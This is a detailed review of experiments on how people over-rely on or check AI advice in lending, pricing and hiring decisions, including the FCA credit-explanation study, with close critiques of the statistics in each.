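Suppose a missed error still costs 10, and a check costs 1 and always finds the truth. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, each check avoids an expected loss of 2, so the overseer should check every decision. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 9% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.9, which is less than the cost of a check, so she should stop checking. Nine errors in every 100 decisions then get through where none did before, but the total cost of those 100 decisions falls from 100 in checking to 90 in errors.

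By the usual measure, those nine errors would count as 100% over-reliance, even though they involve no bias. A reviewer shows automation bias when she departs from the benchmark, either by failing to check when a check is worth the effort or by disregarding contrary evidence she has already seen. To measure this, an experimenter has to set the error rate, the losses and the effort needed to check, tell participants what they are, and see whether checking responds when they change. The clearest test makes checking very easy by putting the contradicting document on the same screen as the recommendation. If a reviewer still accepts the wrong output, the effort of looking up the document cannot be the reason.

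The benchmark also says where to put the criterion. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the standard signal detection result, that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the payoffs. In the 100-case example, a reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

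(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error) = (80 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.4

Because missed errors are so costly, she should reject even when the evidence slightly favours the AI. To turn the 0.4 into a value of c, take its natural logarithm and divide by d′. The best values are about −0.71 for the score-only group and −0.58 for the explanation group. Both groups were far too accepting. With the criterion in the right place, their costs would have been about 60 and 51 instead of 108 and 132, so the explanation would have been worth having. (Simply rejecting all 100 outputs would have cost 80, less than either group managed.)

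Leaning towards the AI can be correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a rational person who works with an alarm should need less evidence to call something a threat when the alarm has gone off than when it hasn't. Fraud analysts who take a flagged payment more seriously than an unflagged one are using the information the system gives them.

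*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses a related method that separates the loss of accuracy by cause. It considers only disagreements and defines over-reliance as following the AI in more of them than a rational decision-maker would. If the files contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, the best possible result is 94 correct decisions, with the AI's answer chosen in 20 of the 34 disagreements.

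The score-only group switched 16 times. With that many switches, it could have made at most 90 correct decisions, so four of the 12 it lost came from relying too little and the other eight from switching in the wrong cases. The explanation group switched 25 times and lost five decisions by relying too much and four by switching in the wrong cases. By this measure, the explanation halved the losses from switching in the wrong cases but turned slight under-reliance into over-reliance. In real files, the evidence often doesn't determine the right decision, so the best achievable score is lower and researchers have to estimate it.

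The same paper argues that someone who reasoned perfectly, and already had the case file and the AI's recommendation, would gain nothing from an explanation, because it contains no further information about the case. On this view, explanations can only help people process the information they already have. But the argument assumes that the model and the reviewer have the same data. If the model received another person's missed payments by mistake, an attribution that mentions them would give the reviewer information that is not in the file.

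### Why a better AI may get less scrutiny

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice between checking and accepting, and tests the model on recruiters. An employer uses an AI's signal to work out the probability that a candidate is good. She can decide on that basis, or learn the truth first, which reduces her payoff by C. If a correct decision is worth 1, she checks only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.1, she checks a candidate who seems 85% likely to be good but hires one at 95% without checking.

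A more precise AI pushes more candidates towards 0% or 100%, so she checks fewer. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she checks everyone, or with a perfect one. With any AI in between, she makes some mistakes, so over part of the range a better AI leads to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that a check always reveals the truth. He argues that the tension between precision and effort would remain if checks only made her more accurate, though a useless AI would no longer lead to perfect decisions.

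He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for their mathematical ability, which he could score because the applications came from a survey that had tested it. A computer assigned them to no AI or to one that was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases, and the instructions told them which. They practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and the other 32 counted. Leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, his estimates come to roughly this:

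| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agree with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate put in less effort than those whose AI was 75% accurate, spending about 11 seconds less on each application. They also agreed with their AI more often.

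The evidence that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions is much weaker. Dell'Acqua describes them as less accurate in the summary, but when decisions are scored only as right or wrong, the gap is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the gap is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

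A more basic problem with the phrase "falling asleep" is that recruiters with the 85% AI lost more accuracy through bad overrides than through inattention. They got 74% of decisions right, but would have got about 85% right by accepting every recommendation. It is also odd that recruiters with the weaker AI agreed with it only 53% of the time. Recruiters who were right 72% of the time and never saw that AI would agree with it in about 61% of cases, if their errors were unrelated to its errors. The group that did see it seems to have leaned against its recommendations, which suggests that a poor reputation may do more than make people check an AI's work.

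### Time, clicks and eye movements

Researchers use decision time as a sign of effort because it is easy to record, but it is hard to interpret. A reviewer may take longer because she is checking the file, because the explanation is long, or because she can't decide whether to believe it.

Dell'Acqua hid the parts of each application behind buttons to count what recruiters opened. Recruiters without AI clicked about eight times per application. Those with the 75% AI took 50% longer but averaged less than one extra click, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have spent the extra ten seconds reading the same information more carefully, or hesitating.

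An eye tracker gives more detail by recording where on the screen a person looks and for how long. Both methods are better at showing that a reviewer neglected evidence than that she considered it carefully. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation without opening the letter that contradicts it didn't check. If she did open the letter, she may have misunderstood it or believed the AI over the evidence. This kind of record would have helped with Beck and colleagues' emissions figures, where nobody knows how many of the missed errors participants had looked at properly.

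### Trust questionnaires

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* used a typical trust questionnaire. People rate six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI," on a seven-point scale, and the average of their ratings is their trust score.

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) examined the 128 most cited articles in the field and found that 88 measured trust only once and 35 used their own questions. The most common standard questionnaire, by Jian and colleagues, dates from 2000. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems in operation. They found that trust and distrust were two separate factors, not the single scale the questionnaire's designers had proposed, so subtracting one from the other to get a single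 score may hide a change in either.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on a carefully built 12-item questionnaire and its three-item version both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. It also reports that the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system, but that intention was measured by survey too.

What people say about relying on an AI only loosely predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported a greater willingness to rely on an AI did follow its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it and about 7% of the variation in their use of its explanations. People who used the underlying evidence reported less willingness to rely on the AI. If that carries over to lending,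 the reviewers who express most trust may look at the file least, although a correlation cannot show which came first.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance, and proposes asking about trust after each decision instead. Reported trust can also change without a change in behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists a study by Wang and Yin that found a positive effect on reported trust but no effect on behaviour.

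*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons why people's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it. People also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. A loan officer who doubts the model may still follow it because she would have to justify an override to her manager.

A questionnaire would not show whether people accepted the right outputs, even if it predicted acceptance perfectly. In the 100-case example, the explanation group would probably report more trust, but it let three more errors through.

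### Confidence

Reviewers' confidence in their own decisions matters because it guides when they defer. They are well calibrated if they are right in about 80% of the decisions of which they say they are 80% sure. The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy. If the explanation group were 95% sure on average, it would be overconfident by ten points, since it was right in 85% of cases. This average can hide a lot. A reviewer who says "85%" every time is perfectly calibrated and gives no clue as to which of her decisions need a second look. (Economists measure confidence with bets, which a later section covers.)

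*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used a cruder measure, asking 249 online participants to estimate how many of six logic problems they had got right with AI advice. Those who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those whose estimate was exact. They also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right (27% against 58%). The paper concludes that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on AI.

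That may be true, but the measure itself produces part of the result. The researchers subtracted each participant's actual score from their estimate, so people who did badly on those six problems, for instance by ignoring good advice, were more likely to count as overconfident. Later scores are consistent with this. Participants who went through a tutorial then solved six more problems. The accuracy of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%, while that of the overestimators rose from 46% to 51%, a change that could be due to chance. Scores tend to move towards the average when researchers sort people by one short, noisy test and then give them another. A safer design would measure confidence on one set of cases and reliance on a different set.

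## Online experiments in which lay people judge loans and prices with AI advice

Most experiments on how explanations affect financial judgements use lay people. Researchers recruit them through websites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific and pay them a few dollars to judge about a dozen loans or prices. One of the earliest and largest of these projects was about apartments.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

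Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Four groups had help from a model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its formula or only the price it produced. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price, with one exception, so that almost nothing differed among the first four groups except the presentation.

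In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. Ten of the 12 were ordinary. The other two had one bedroom and more than one bathroom, and the model priced them much too high because it did not account for the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms. One was a real apartment with two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other and gave it three bathrooms, so the model priced it $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom.

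People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model well enough to guess its predictions better than any other group. But their prices differed from the model's by about as much as the prices of people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have gained by following it more closely. Those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than the black-box group, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

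On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the output (p = 0.003). Seeing how the model worked made them worse at correcting a large mistake. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but those who saw a formula ended up further from the actual sale price. People without a model did better on that apartment than people with one.

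The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere, and the results from 750 new participants were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard that there was a model. Those who saw a formula corrected the two large mistakes as well as everyone else did (p = 0.34 and 0.85), and their weight of advice was no higher.

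A pilot for that third experiment revealed a general problem with two-stage designs. Participants gave a first estimate of each apartment's price just before they saw the model's prediction for it. The first estimates of those who had the two-feature formula were already closer to the model's prices than other people's were, apparently because they had learned to price apartments the way the model did. A reviewer's "own" judgement may therefore be influenced by the explanations she saw on earlier cases, and an experimenter who measures only how often she switches will miss that influence.

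In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices when there was no warning (p < 0.001 for both unusual apartments), but the difference was not significant when there was one. The gap closed for one apartment (p = 0.996). For the other, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it only shrank (p = 0.10), and a rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that the shrinkage could be due to chance.

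### Risk scores and the no-explanation arm

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied decisions about lending and about releasing defendants before trial. They asked whether people who used a risk score met standards of accuracy, reliability and fairness. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of these experiments, reports that participants who saw risk scores made more biased decisions and became more averse to risk. It gives these results for the two tasks together, so they do not show how risk scores affected lending decisions alone.

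Greater risk aversion is easy to mistake for a change in trust. A reviewer who has grown more cautious may reject an applicant with a 15% risk of default whom she would otherwise have approved, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed. If the AI also recommended rejection, the experimenter would record this as greater reliance on the AI.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations more directly, though neither task involved lending. Half of their 300 Mechanical Turk workers judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. Each worker judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after every one. In each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short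 if-then rule explaining it. The AI was right in about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases.

Seeing the AI's predictions raised accuracy on the income task, and adding the rule made no further detectable difference (p = 0.28). Neither the predictions nor the rule made a detectable difference on the reoffending task. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, with or without the rule. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had done the reoffending task with predictions but no explanations.

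On the income task, people shown AI predictions and rules did much better than people without AI (p < 0.001). Without the score-only arm, this improvement would have looked like a benefit of the explanations.

Alufaisan and colleagues say that low statistical power does not explain their null result. That is fair for medium-sized effects, which they planned the study to detect, but it could easily have missed a three-point improvement in accuracy, which would matter to a lender. In the reoffending group without AI, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of 50 will often miss a difference of less than about five points.

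### Predicted profits and losses beside the recommendation

Later experiments gave lay people loan applications to judge. A separate section below covers those in which participants could question a chatbot about the advice. In the peer-to-peer lending pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, the AI was wrong on four of 12 applications, and two groups of participants saw explanations. One group saw the profit or loss that the model predicted from lending and from not lending. The other saw feature weights for the model as a whole, which were the same for every applicant.

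People who saw feature weights accepted 62.5% of the wrong recommendations, almost the same as the 62% accepted by people who saw no explanation. People who saw predicted profits and losses accepted 71%, the rise described earlier, which could be chance. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, at 65.9% with no explanation, 65.5% with predicted profits and losses, and 66.9% with feature weights.

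Accepting all 12 recommendations would have given 66.7% accuracy. On average, each participant corrected about 1.4 of the AI's four errors and wrongly overrode about 1.5 of its eight correct recommendations. Participants could tell right from wrong recommendations to some extent, but there were twice as many right ones, so even a fairly low rate of wrong overrides offset the corrections.

Most of the extra acceptance of the model's advice came from cases where it predicted a loss. When participants saw a predicted loss, they followed the recommendation 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the same applications with no explanation and 68% with feature weights (p = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If a larger study confirms the result, a bank that displays predicted losses should expect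 its reviewers to reject more good applicants whom the model has misjudged, but not necessarily to approve more bad loans.

### Four kinds of explanation on the same loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation. They divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no AI, one had AI predictions without an explanation, and the other four had predictions explained by similar past cases, SHAP attributions, if-then rules or counterfactuals. The five groups with AI also saw the model's overall accuracy (83%) and its confidence in each prediction. Participants practised on eight loan applications with feedback, then judged eight more, three of which the AI got wrong.

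The researchers predicted that SHAP attributions would give the highest accuracy. They set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Neither attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met it, though the estimated effect on accuracy was positive for both.

In the abstract, Cau and Spano nevertheless credit counterfactuals with improving accuracy, based on tests they ran after seeing the main results. They link the improvement to people following correct predictions more often, but the regression coefficients suggest that counterfactuals instead helped people reject wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, counterfactuals appear to have more than doubled the odds of a correct decision (a rise of 0.87 in the log-odds). When the AI was right, they appear to have made almost no difference, because a second coefficient of −0.84 cancels nearly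 all of that rise. This reading assumes that the regression used wrong predictions as its baseline category.

A bank would want an explanation to have this effect, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one of many unplanned comparisons. Each arm had about 48 people who each saw three wrong recommendations, which gives about 144 observations per arm. Reliably detecting even a rise from 40% to 50% in errors caught takes several hundred. It is also unclear whether the comparison group saw the AI without an explanation, which is the comparison that matters.

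The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a prediction, and people found those cases easier. Among people who saw the AI's output, 85% followed a mistaken approval that the model made with high confidence, while 44% followed a correct rejection that it made with low confidence. Overall, they accepted 77% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 31% of the right ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, barely better than chance and worse than the 62.5% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

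The study also measured "need for cognition", the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. Participants who scored high on it were no more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and did not find the task easier (p = 0.47), though they might be expected to read explanations more carefully and gain more from them. The measure was crude, based on six questionnaire items and a split at the median, so the result does not rule out a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a lender would gain little by choosing reviewers on this trait.

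### Do explanations turn right judgements into wrong ones?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, published in 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Of these, 102 also saw SHAP attributions. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was wrong on half of the cars. They then counted "negative consultations", in which a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one.

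On average, participants abandoned a right answer about once and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times. The paper reports that explanations indirectly increase switches from right to wrong answers. People who see an explanation find the AI more transparent. They then trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and each of these attitudes is associated with abandoning more right answers.

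Only the first step in this chain, whether participants saw explanations, was randomly assigned. Participants reported trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had already followed it on several cars.

The direct comparison between the two arms gives much weaker support than the paper's conclusion suggests. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches is 0.105, or about 0.3 more harmful switches per person over 12 cars, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The chain of effects through transparency, trust and responsibility would add only about 0.2 harmful switches per person, if the paper's coefficients are standardised, as they appear to be.

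In the study by Matschak and colleagues, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.139). The paper also reports that transparency directly reduces harmful switches, but the relationship turns negative only when the statistical model holds trust and responsibility constant. Transparency and trust were so closely related (0.774) that few participants can have found the AI transparent without also trusting it, so this estimate rests on the few who did.

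| Study | Task | People and arms | AI wrong | Effect of explanation on accuracy | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | Apartment prices | 1,250; formula or black box, with 2 or 8 features; no model | Badly wrong on 2 of 12 | No gain on ordinary apartments | Higher on the three-bathroom apartment |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Income and reoffending | 300; no AI, AI, AI with rule | About 16% and 31% | None detected | None detected |
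| Jakubik and colleagues | Peer-to-peer loans | 121; AI, AI with predicted outcomes, AI with feature weights | 4 of 12 | None detected | Up 9 points with predicted outcomes (could be chance) |
| Cau and Spano | Loan approval | 288; no AI, AI, AI with one of four explanations | 3 of 8 | None passed the preset threshold | Possibly lower with counterfactuals |
| Matschak and colleagues | Car prices | 200; AI, AI with SHAP | 6 of 12 | Little change | 0.3 more harmful switches per person (could be chance) |

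### Too much information

Researchers have offered several accounts of why explanations so rarely improve accuracy in these experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload, meaning that people who are busy with a formula overlook something odd about the apartment. Their fourth experiment fits this account well, because a warning that pointed to the oddity helped. In the first two experiments, the group that saw an eight-feature formula had the most to read and also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

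The researchers considered whether the result could instead be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. People who knew the formula could work out the model's inflated price in advance and may have stuck to it. But the fourth experiment dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, and people who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole cause.

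"Misdirected attention" describes the result better than "overload", which may be too strong a word because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, and that takes a few seconds to read. People who followed the formula's arithmetic were treating the number of bathrooms as a quantity to multiply, rather than as a strange number for a one-bedroom apartment.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people struggle to take in explanations. If people did struggle, one would expect them to decide more slowly, but explanations did not noticeably lengthen decisions in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues. In the study by Jakubik and colleagues, adding just two dollar figures, which should be easy to take in, may have increased acceptance of wrong advice. Cau and Spano found that participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, yet the counterfactual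 arm had the more promising results.

### The explanation as a sign of competence

People may also take the presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is good, and stop checking individual recommendations. Jakubik and colleagues mention this idea from earlier research. If it is true, explanations should make people accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, and the content of the explanations should make little difference.

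The best support comes from an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, summarised by Jakubik and colleagues. People trying to detect deception followed the AI significantly more often when it gave explanations, even when their content was random. The loan pilot also offers some support, because acceptance rose with predicted outcomes for both right recommendations (from about 80% to 84%) and wrong ones. But feature weights, which looked at least as technical, had no such effect on wrong recommendations. A predicted loss also gives people a specific reason to refuse a loan, so its content may have persuaded them.

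The apartment experiments count against this account. In the first one, people who saw the two-feature formula reported more confidence in the model but did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although an impression of competence should have had that effect there too. Participants in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues neither followed the AI more nor felt surer of their decisions when they saw rules. In the car experiment, trust was correlated with harmful switches, but this does not establish that trust caused them.

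If lay people do look for a sign of competence, the model's stated confidence seems to be a stronger sign than an explanation. It strongly influenced Cau and Spano's participants, even when the recommendation was wrong.

### No means of checking the output

A third account is that explanations fail because they do not help people tell whether the output is right. A lay participant who reads that an applicant's debt counted against him still doesn't know whether it was given too much weight. This account predicts that most explanations will make no difference, which is the most common result in the table.

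This interpretation fits the peer-to-peer pilot especially well, because its feature weights were the same for every applicant and so could not show participants when the model had misjudged a particular one. It also fits what Cau and Spano's participants wrote afterwards. Ten people who saw SHAP attributions said they needed to know why the attributes had received those weights. Counterfactuals may be easier to test against common sense, because they show what would have to change for a different decision, and participants can judge whether that change should matter. This would explain why counterfactuals seemed to help when recommendations were wrong, if that result is real.

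The apartment experiments are the exception, because participants who saw the formula had a way to check the model. The formula showed that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, but participants missed the significance of this. The researchers used the same formula to work out which apartments would make the model fail, so someone looking for flaws could have found them.

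The most plausible reason for the null results on loans is therefore that participants had no way to check the AI's advice, while misdirected attention better explains the apartment results. The idea that people read explanations as a sign of competence has the least support in these studies, though Lai and Tan's random explanations are a good reason not to discard it. None of the loan experiments separated errors that the explanation could expose from errors that it could not, which would be the most direct way to test whether being able to check the advice matters.

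### From online workers to trained overseers

The apartment result probably applies to professionals too, because it did not come from a lack of knowledge. Most adults can see that three bathrooms are too many for a one-bedroom apartment, and participants corrected the price better when something drew their attention to the mismatch. A loan officer who is following a list of each factor's contribution to the AI's advice could miss an odd entry in the file in the same way.

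The null results on loans are much harder to apply to people who oversee AI financial decisions, because these participants had little knowledge of lending to check an explanation against. Participants in Cau and Spano's study rated their experience of loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Jakubik and colleagues asked participants how proficient they were in lending but reported no results by proficiency. Explanations may have failed to help because they were useless or because the participants did not know enough to use them.

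Knowledge of the task may matter. Cau and Spano cite a 2022 study by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which feature contributions helped people more if they had some expertise in the task. The contrast between lay people and working loan evaluators also hints at this. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the evaluators' overrides were mostly useful when they responded to inconsistencies in the algorithm's reasoning.

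Online workers also had less reason than bank employees to check the AI's advice. Cau and Spano paid 12 pence for each correct loan decision, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid the same fee regardless of accuracy. The car experiment's findings on responsibility are a particularly uncertain guide to what happens in a bank, where the file names the employee responsible.

A bank also can't use these studies to estimate how often its staff would over-rely on AI. Participants saw between eight and 50 cases in one sitting, and the AI was wrong in a sixth to a half of them. Someone who reviews applications all year has time to learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Lay participants more directly represent customers, who act as overseers when they check decisions about their own applications. A regulator's experiment has tested customers on faulty credit decisions.

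## An experiment on whether consumers can spot a faulty credit decision

In February 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, published an experiment on consumers run by its staff and two academics. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card, and recorded who accepted and who challenged decisions that an algorithm had helped to make.

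### What participants saw

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific. Half were women and the median age was 38. Each person judged five applications in random order. For each one, they read a profile and then a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They were to treat the profile as true and as their own. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", which did not count as correct. They knew the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for every correct answer.

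The algorithm was a small decision tree, built from real credit files, that predicted whether a customer would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly approved one applicant, correctly rejected another, and wrongly rejected the other three.

One of these was based on wrong data. The profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message listed one, and the algorithm had rejected the application because of it. Participants could catch this error by comparing the message with the profile.

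The other two rejections rested on flawed logic. One applicant did have a debt collection account, but he also earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of his credit limit. The algorithm based its decision only on the debt collection account. The other applicant had one late payment, was using 80% of her limit and had paid off 2% of her credit, and the algorithm did not factor in her income of £280,000. Nothing in these messages contradicted the profile, so participants had to decide that the income should have counted.

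A computer assigned each participant to one of four explanations. For the applicant with £180,000, they looked like this:

| Explanation | What the lender's message contained |
|---|---|
| Data list | All six items available to the algorithm, including those it ignored, with the average for past applicants and the source of each |
| Factors used | Only the debt collection account, marked "most important", and the fact that it made approval less likely |
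| Combined | The same single item, plus the average and the source |
| Combined with rule | The same again, plus the rule that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts |

The comparison group saw the data list. Every group received an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore compares explanations with one another and cannot show whether any of them is better than none. The data list is the closest to an opaque system, since it does not show what the algorithm did with the data, but it does show customers what data the lender holds, which a bare score would not.

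### A split result

These shares of correct judgements come from the regression tables in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). The last column gives an approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between the data list and any other explanation, calculated from the same tables.

| | Data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined with rule | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
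| Correct approval | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% | ±1.0 |
| Correct rejection | 93.6% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 93.5% | ±1.4 |
| Wrong data | 92.5% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 93.0% | ±1.4 |
| Flawed logic, £180,000 income | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 58.9% | ±2.7 |
| Flawed logic, £280,000 income | 51.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 31.5% | ±2.9 |
| All five | 82.1% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 74.7% | ±1.1 |

People who saw the data list were slightly worse at spotting wrong data than those who saw only the factors used, but much better at challenging flawed logic. On the web page for the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, the researchers write that they had not anticipated this and had expected explanations of the decision logic to be more useful for finding faults in it.

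The data list lowered consumers' performance by about three points when the fault was wrong data, but raised it by between five and 20 points when the fault was flawed logic.

The gap on wrong data is wider when counting only participants who also identified the error. After each challenge, they picked a reason from a list. Of those who challenged the wrong-data rejection, 69% of the data-list group chose incorrect data, compared with 80% of the group that saw the factors used. Multiplying by the shares who challenged shows that about 64% of everyone in the first group and 76% in the second both contested the decision and gave the right reason. This measure is probably more relevant to a customer, because the lender warned that it would reconsider only if given a valid reason.

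The data list's effect on people faced with flawed logic is harder to interpret. It may have helped them recognise bad logic, or it may just have made them readier to contest a rejection. All three errors were mistaken rejections, and the one correct rejection was easy to accept because the applicant had four debt collection accounts, used 96% of the credit limit and earned £21,117. Someone who challenged every rejection except those of clearly weak applicants would have scored full marks. Including a few borderline applicants whom the algorithm had rightly rejected would have shown which explanation was correct.

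The £280,000 case is also debatable. The researchers classed the rejection as mistaken based on their own predictions, and nobody observed whether such a customer pays her bills. A cautious credit officer might well refuse someone who has paid late and is close to her limit, whatever she earns. Some participants may have accepted the decision because they agreed with it, although this would not explain why the four groups differed.

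### Why more explanation might hurt

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that an error is easier to spot when there is less to read. The other is that information about the decision logic leads people to check whether the algorithm followed that logic, when they should ask whether the logic is sound.

The experiment was not designed to test either reason, but it contains some evidence on both. In the wrong-data case, the data list had six lines to compare with the profile and the other explanations had one, which fits the first reason. The amount of text does not seem to matter much, since people did just as well with the combined explanation, which added an average and a source to that one line.

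The best evidence for the second reason comes from a comparison, planned in advance, between the combined explanation with the rule and the same explanation without it. Adding the rule lowered correct judgements by 12 points in the £180,000 case, five in the £280,000 case and two in the wrong-data case. The rule was only a sentence or two long, so people are unlikely to have overlooked the error because they had too much to read. They probably saw that one debt collection account was enough for rejection under the rule and stopped checking.

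The researchers do not discuss a simpler explanation for part of the result. The data list showed the applicant's £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166, while the other three messages left income out, so people had to remember it from the profile. In the £280,000 case, most of the fall came with the switch from the data list to the shorter messages, before the rule was added. People may have done worse there because they could no longer see the most important fact. An explanation that listed the factors used and then added "annual income: not considered" would test this.

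### What the sample size can detect

The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, which they chose as a meaningful effect after consulting policy and academic colleagues. Participants in a pre-test had judged 87.5% of decisions correctly, but the main experiment was more complex, so the researchers assumed a baseline of only 50%. This was cautious because yes-or-no answers vary most when half are correct, and more variation requires more participants.

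They also compared three explanations with the data list. With three independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 1.67%. In the sample-size formula given earlier, the 7.84 then becomes about 10.5:

n = 10.5 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,090 per group

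They recruited slightly more, 2,215 per group.

Since people did much better than 50% on most decisions, the experiment could detect effects well below five points: about 2.4 points for wrong data and 1.8 for the average over all five decisions. The three-point gain on wrong data is unlikely to be chance, as it is about four standard errors from zero. The correction covers only the three comparisons within each of the 13 outcomes, but the gain would remain statistically significant after a correction for all 39. It is still smaller than the effect the researchers had called meaningful, though 92.5% of the data-list group caught the error, which left little room for a larger gain.

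The experiment cannot rule out changes of a percentage point or two in how people treat correct decisions, and these could matter to a lender. Suppose a lender rejects a million applicants and 95% of the rejections are right. If an explanation makes people three points more likely to challenge a wrong rejection, it produces 1,500 more justified challenges. If it also makes them one point more likely to challenge a right one, it produces 9,500 more unjustified challenges.

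### What participants said and how well they judged

| | Data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 82% | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Knew what the algorithm's role was | 46% | 41% | 45% | 34% |

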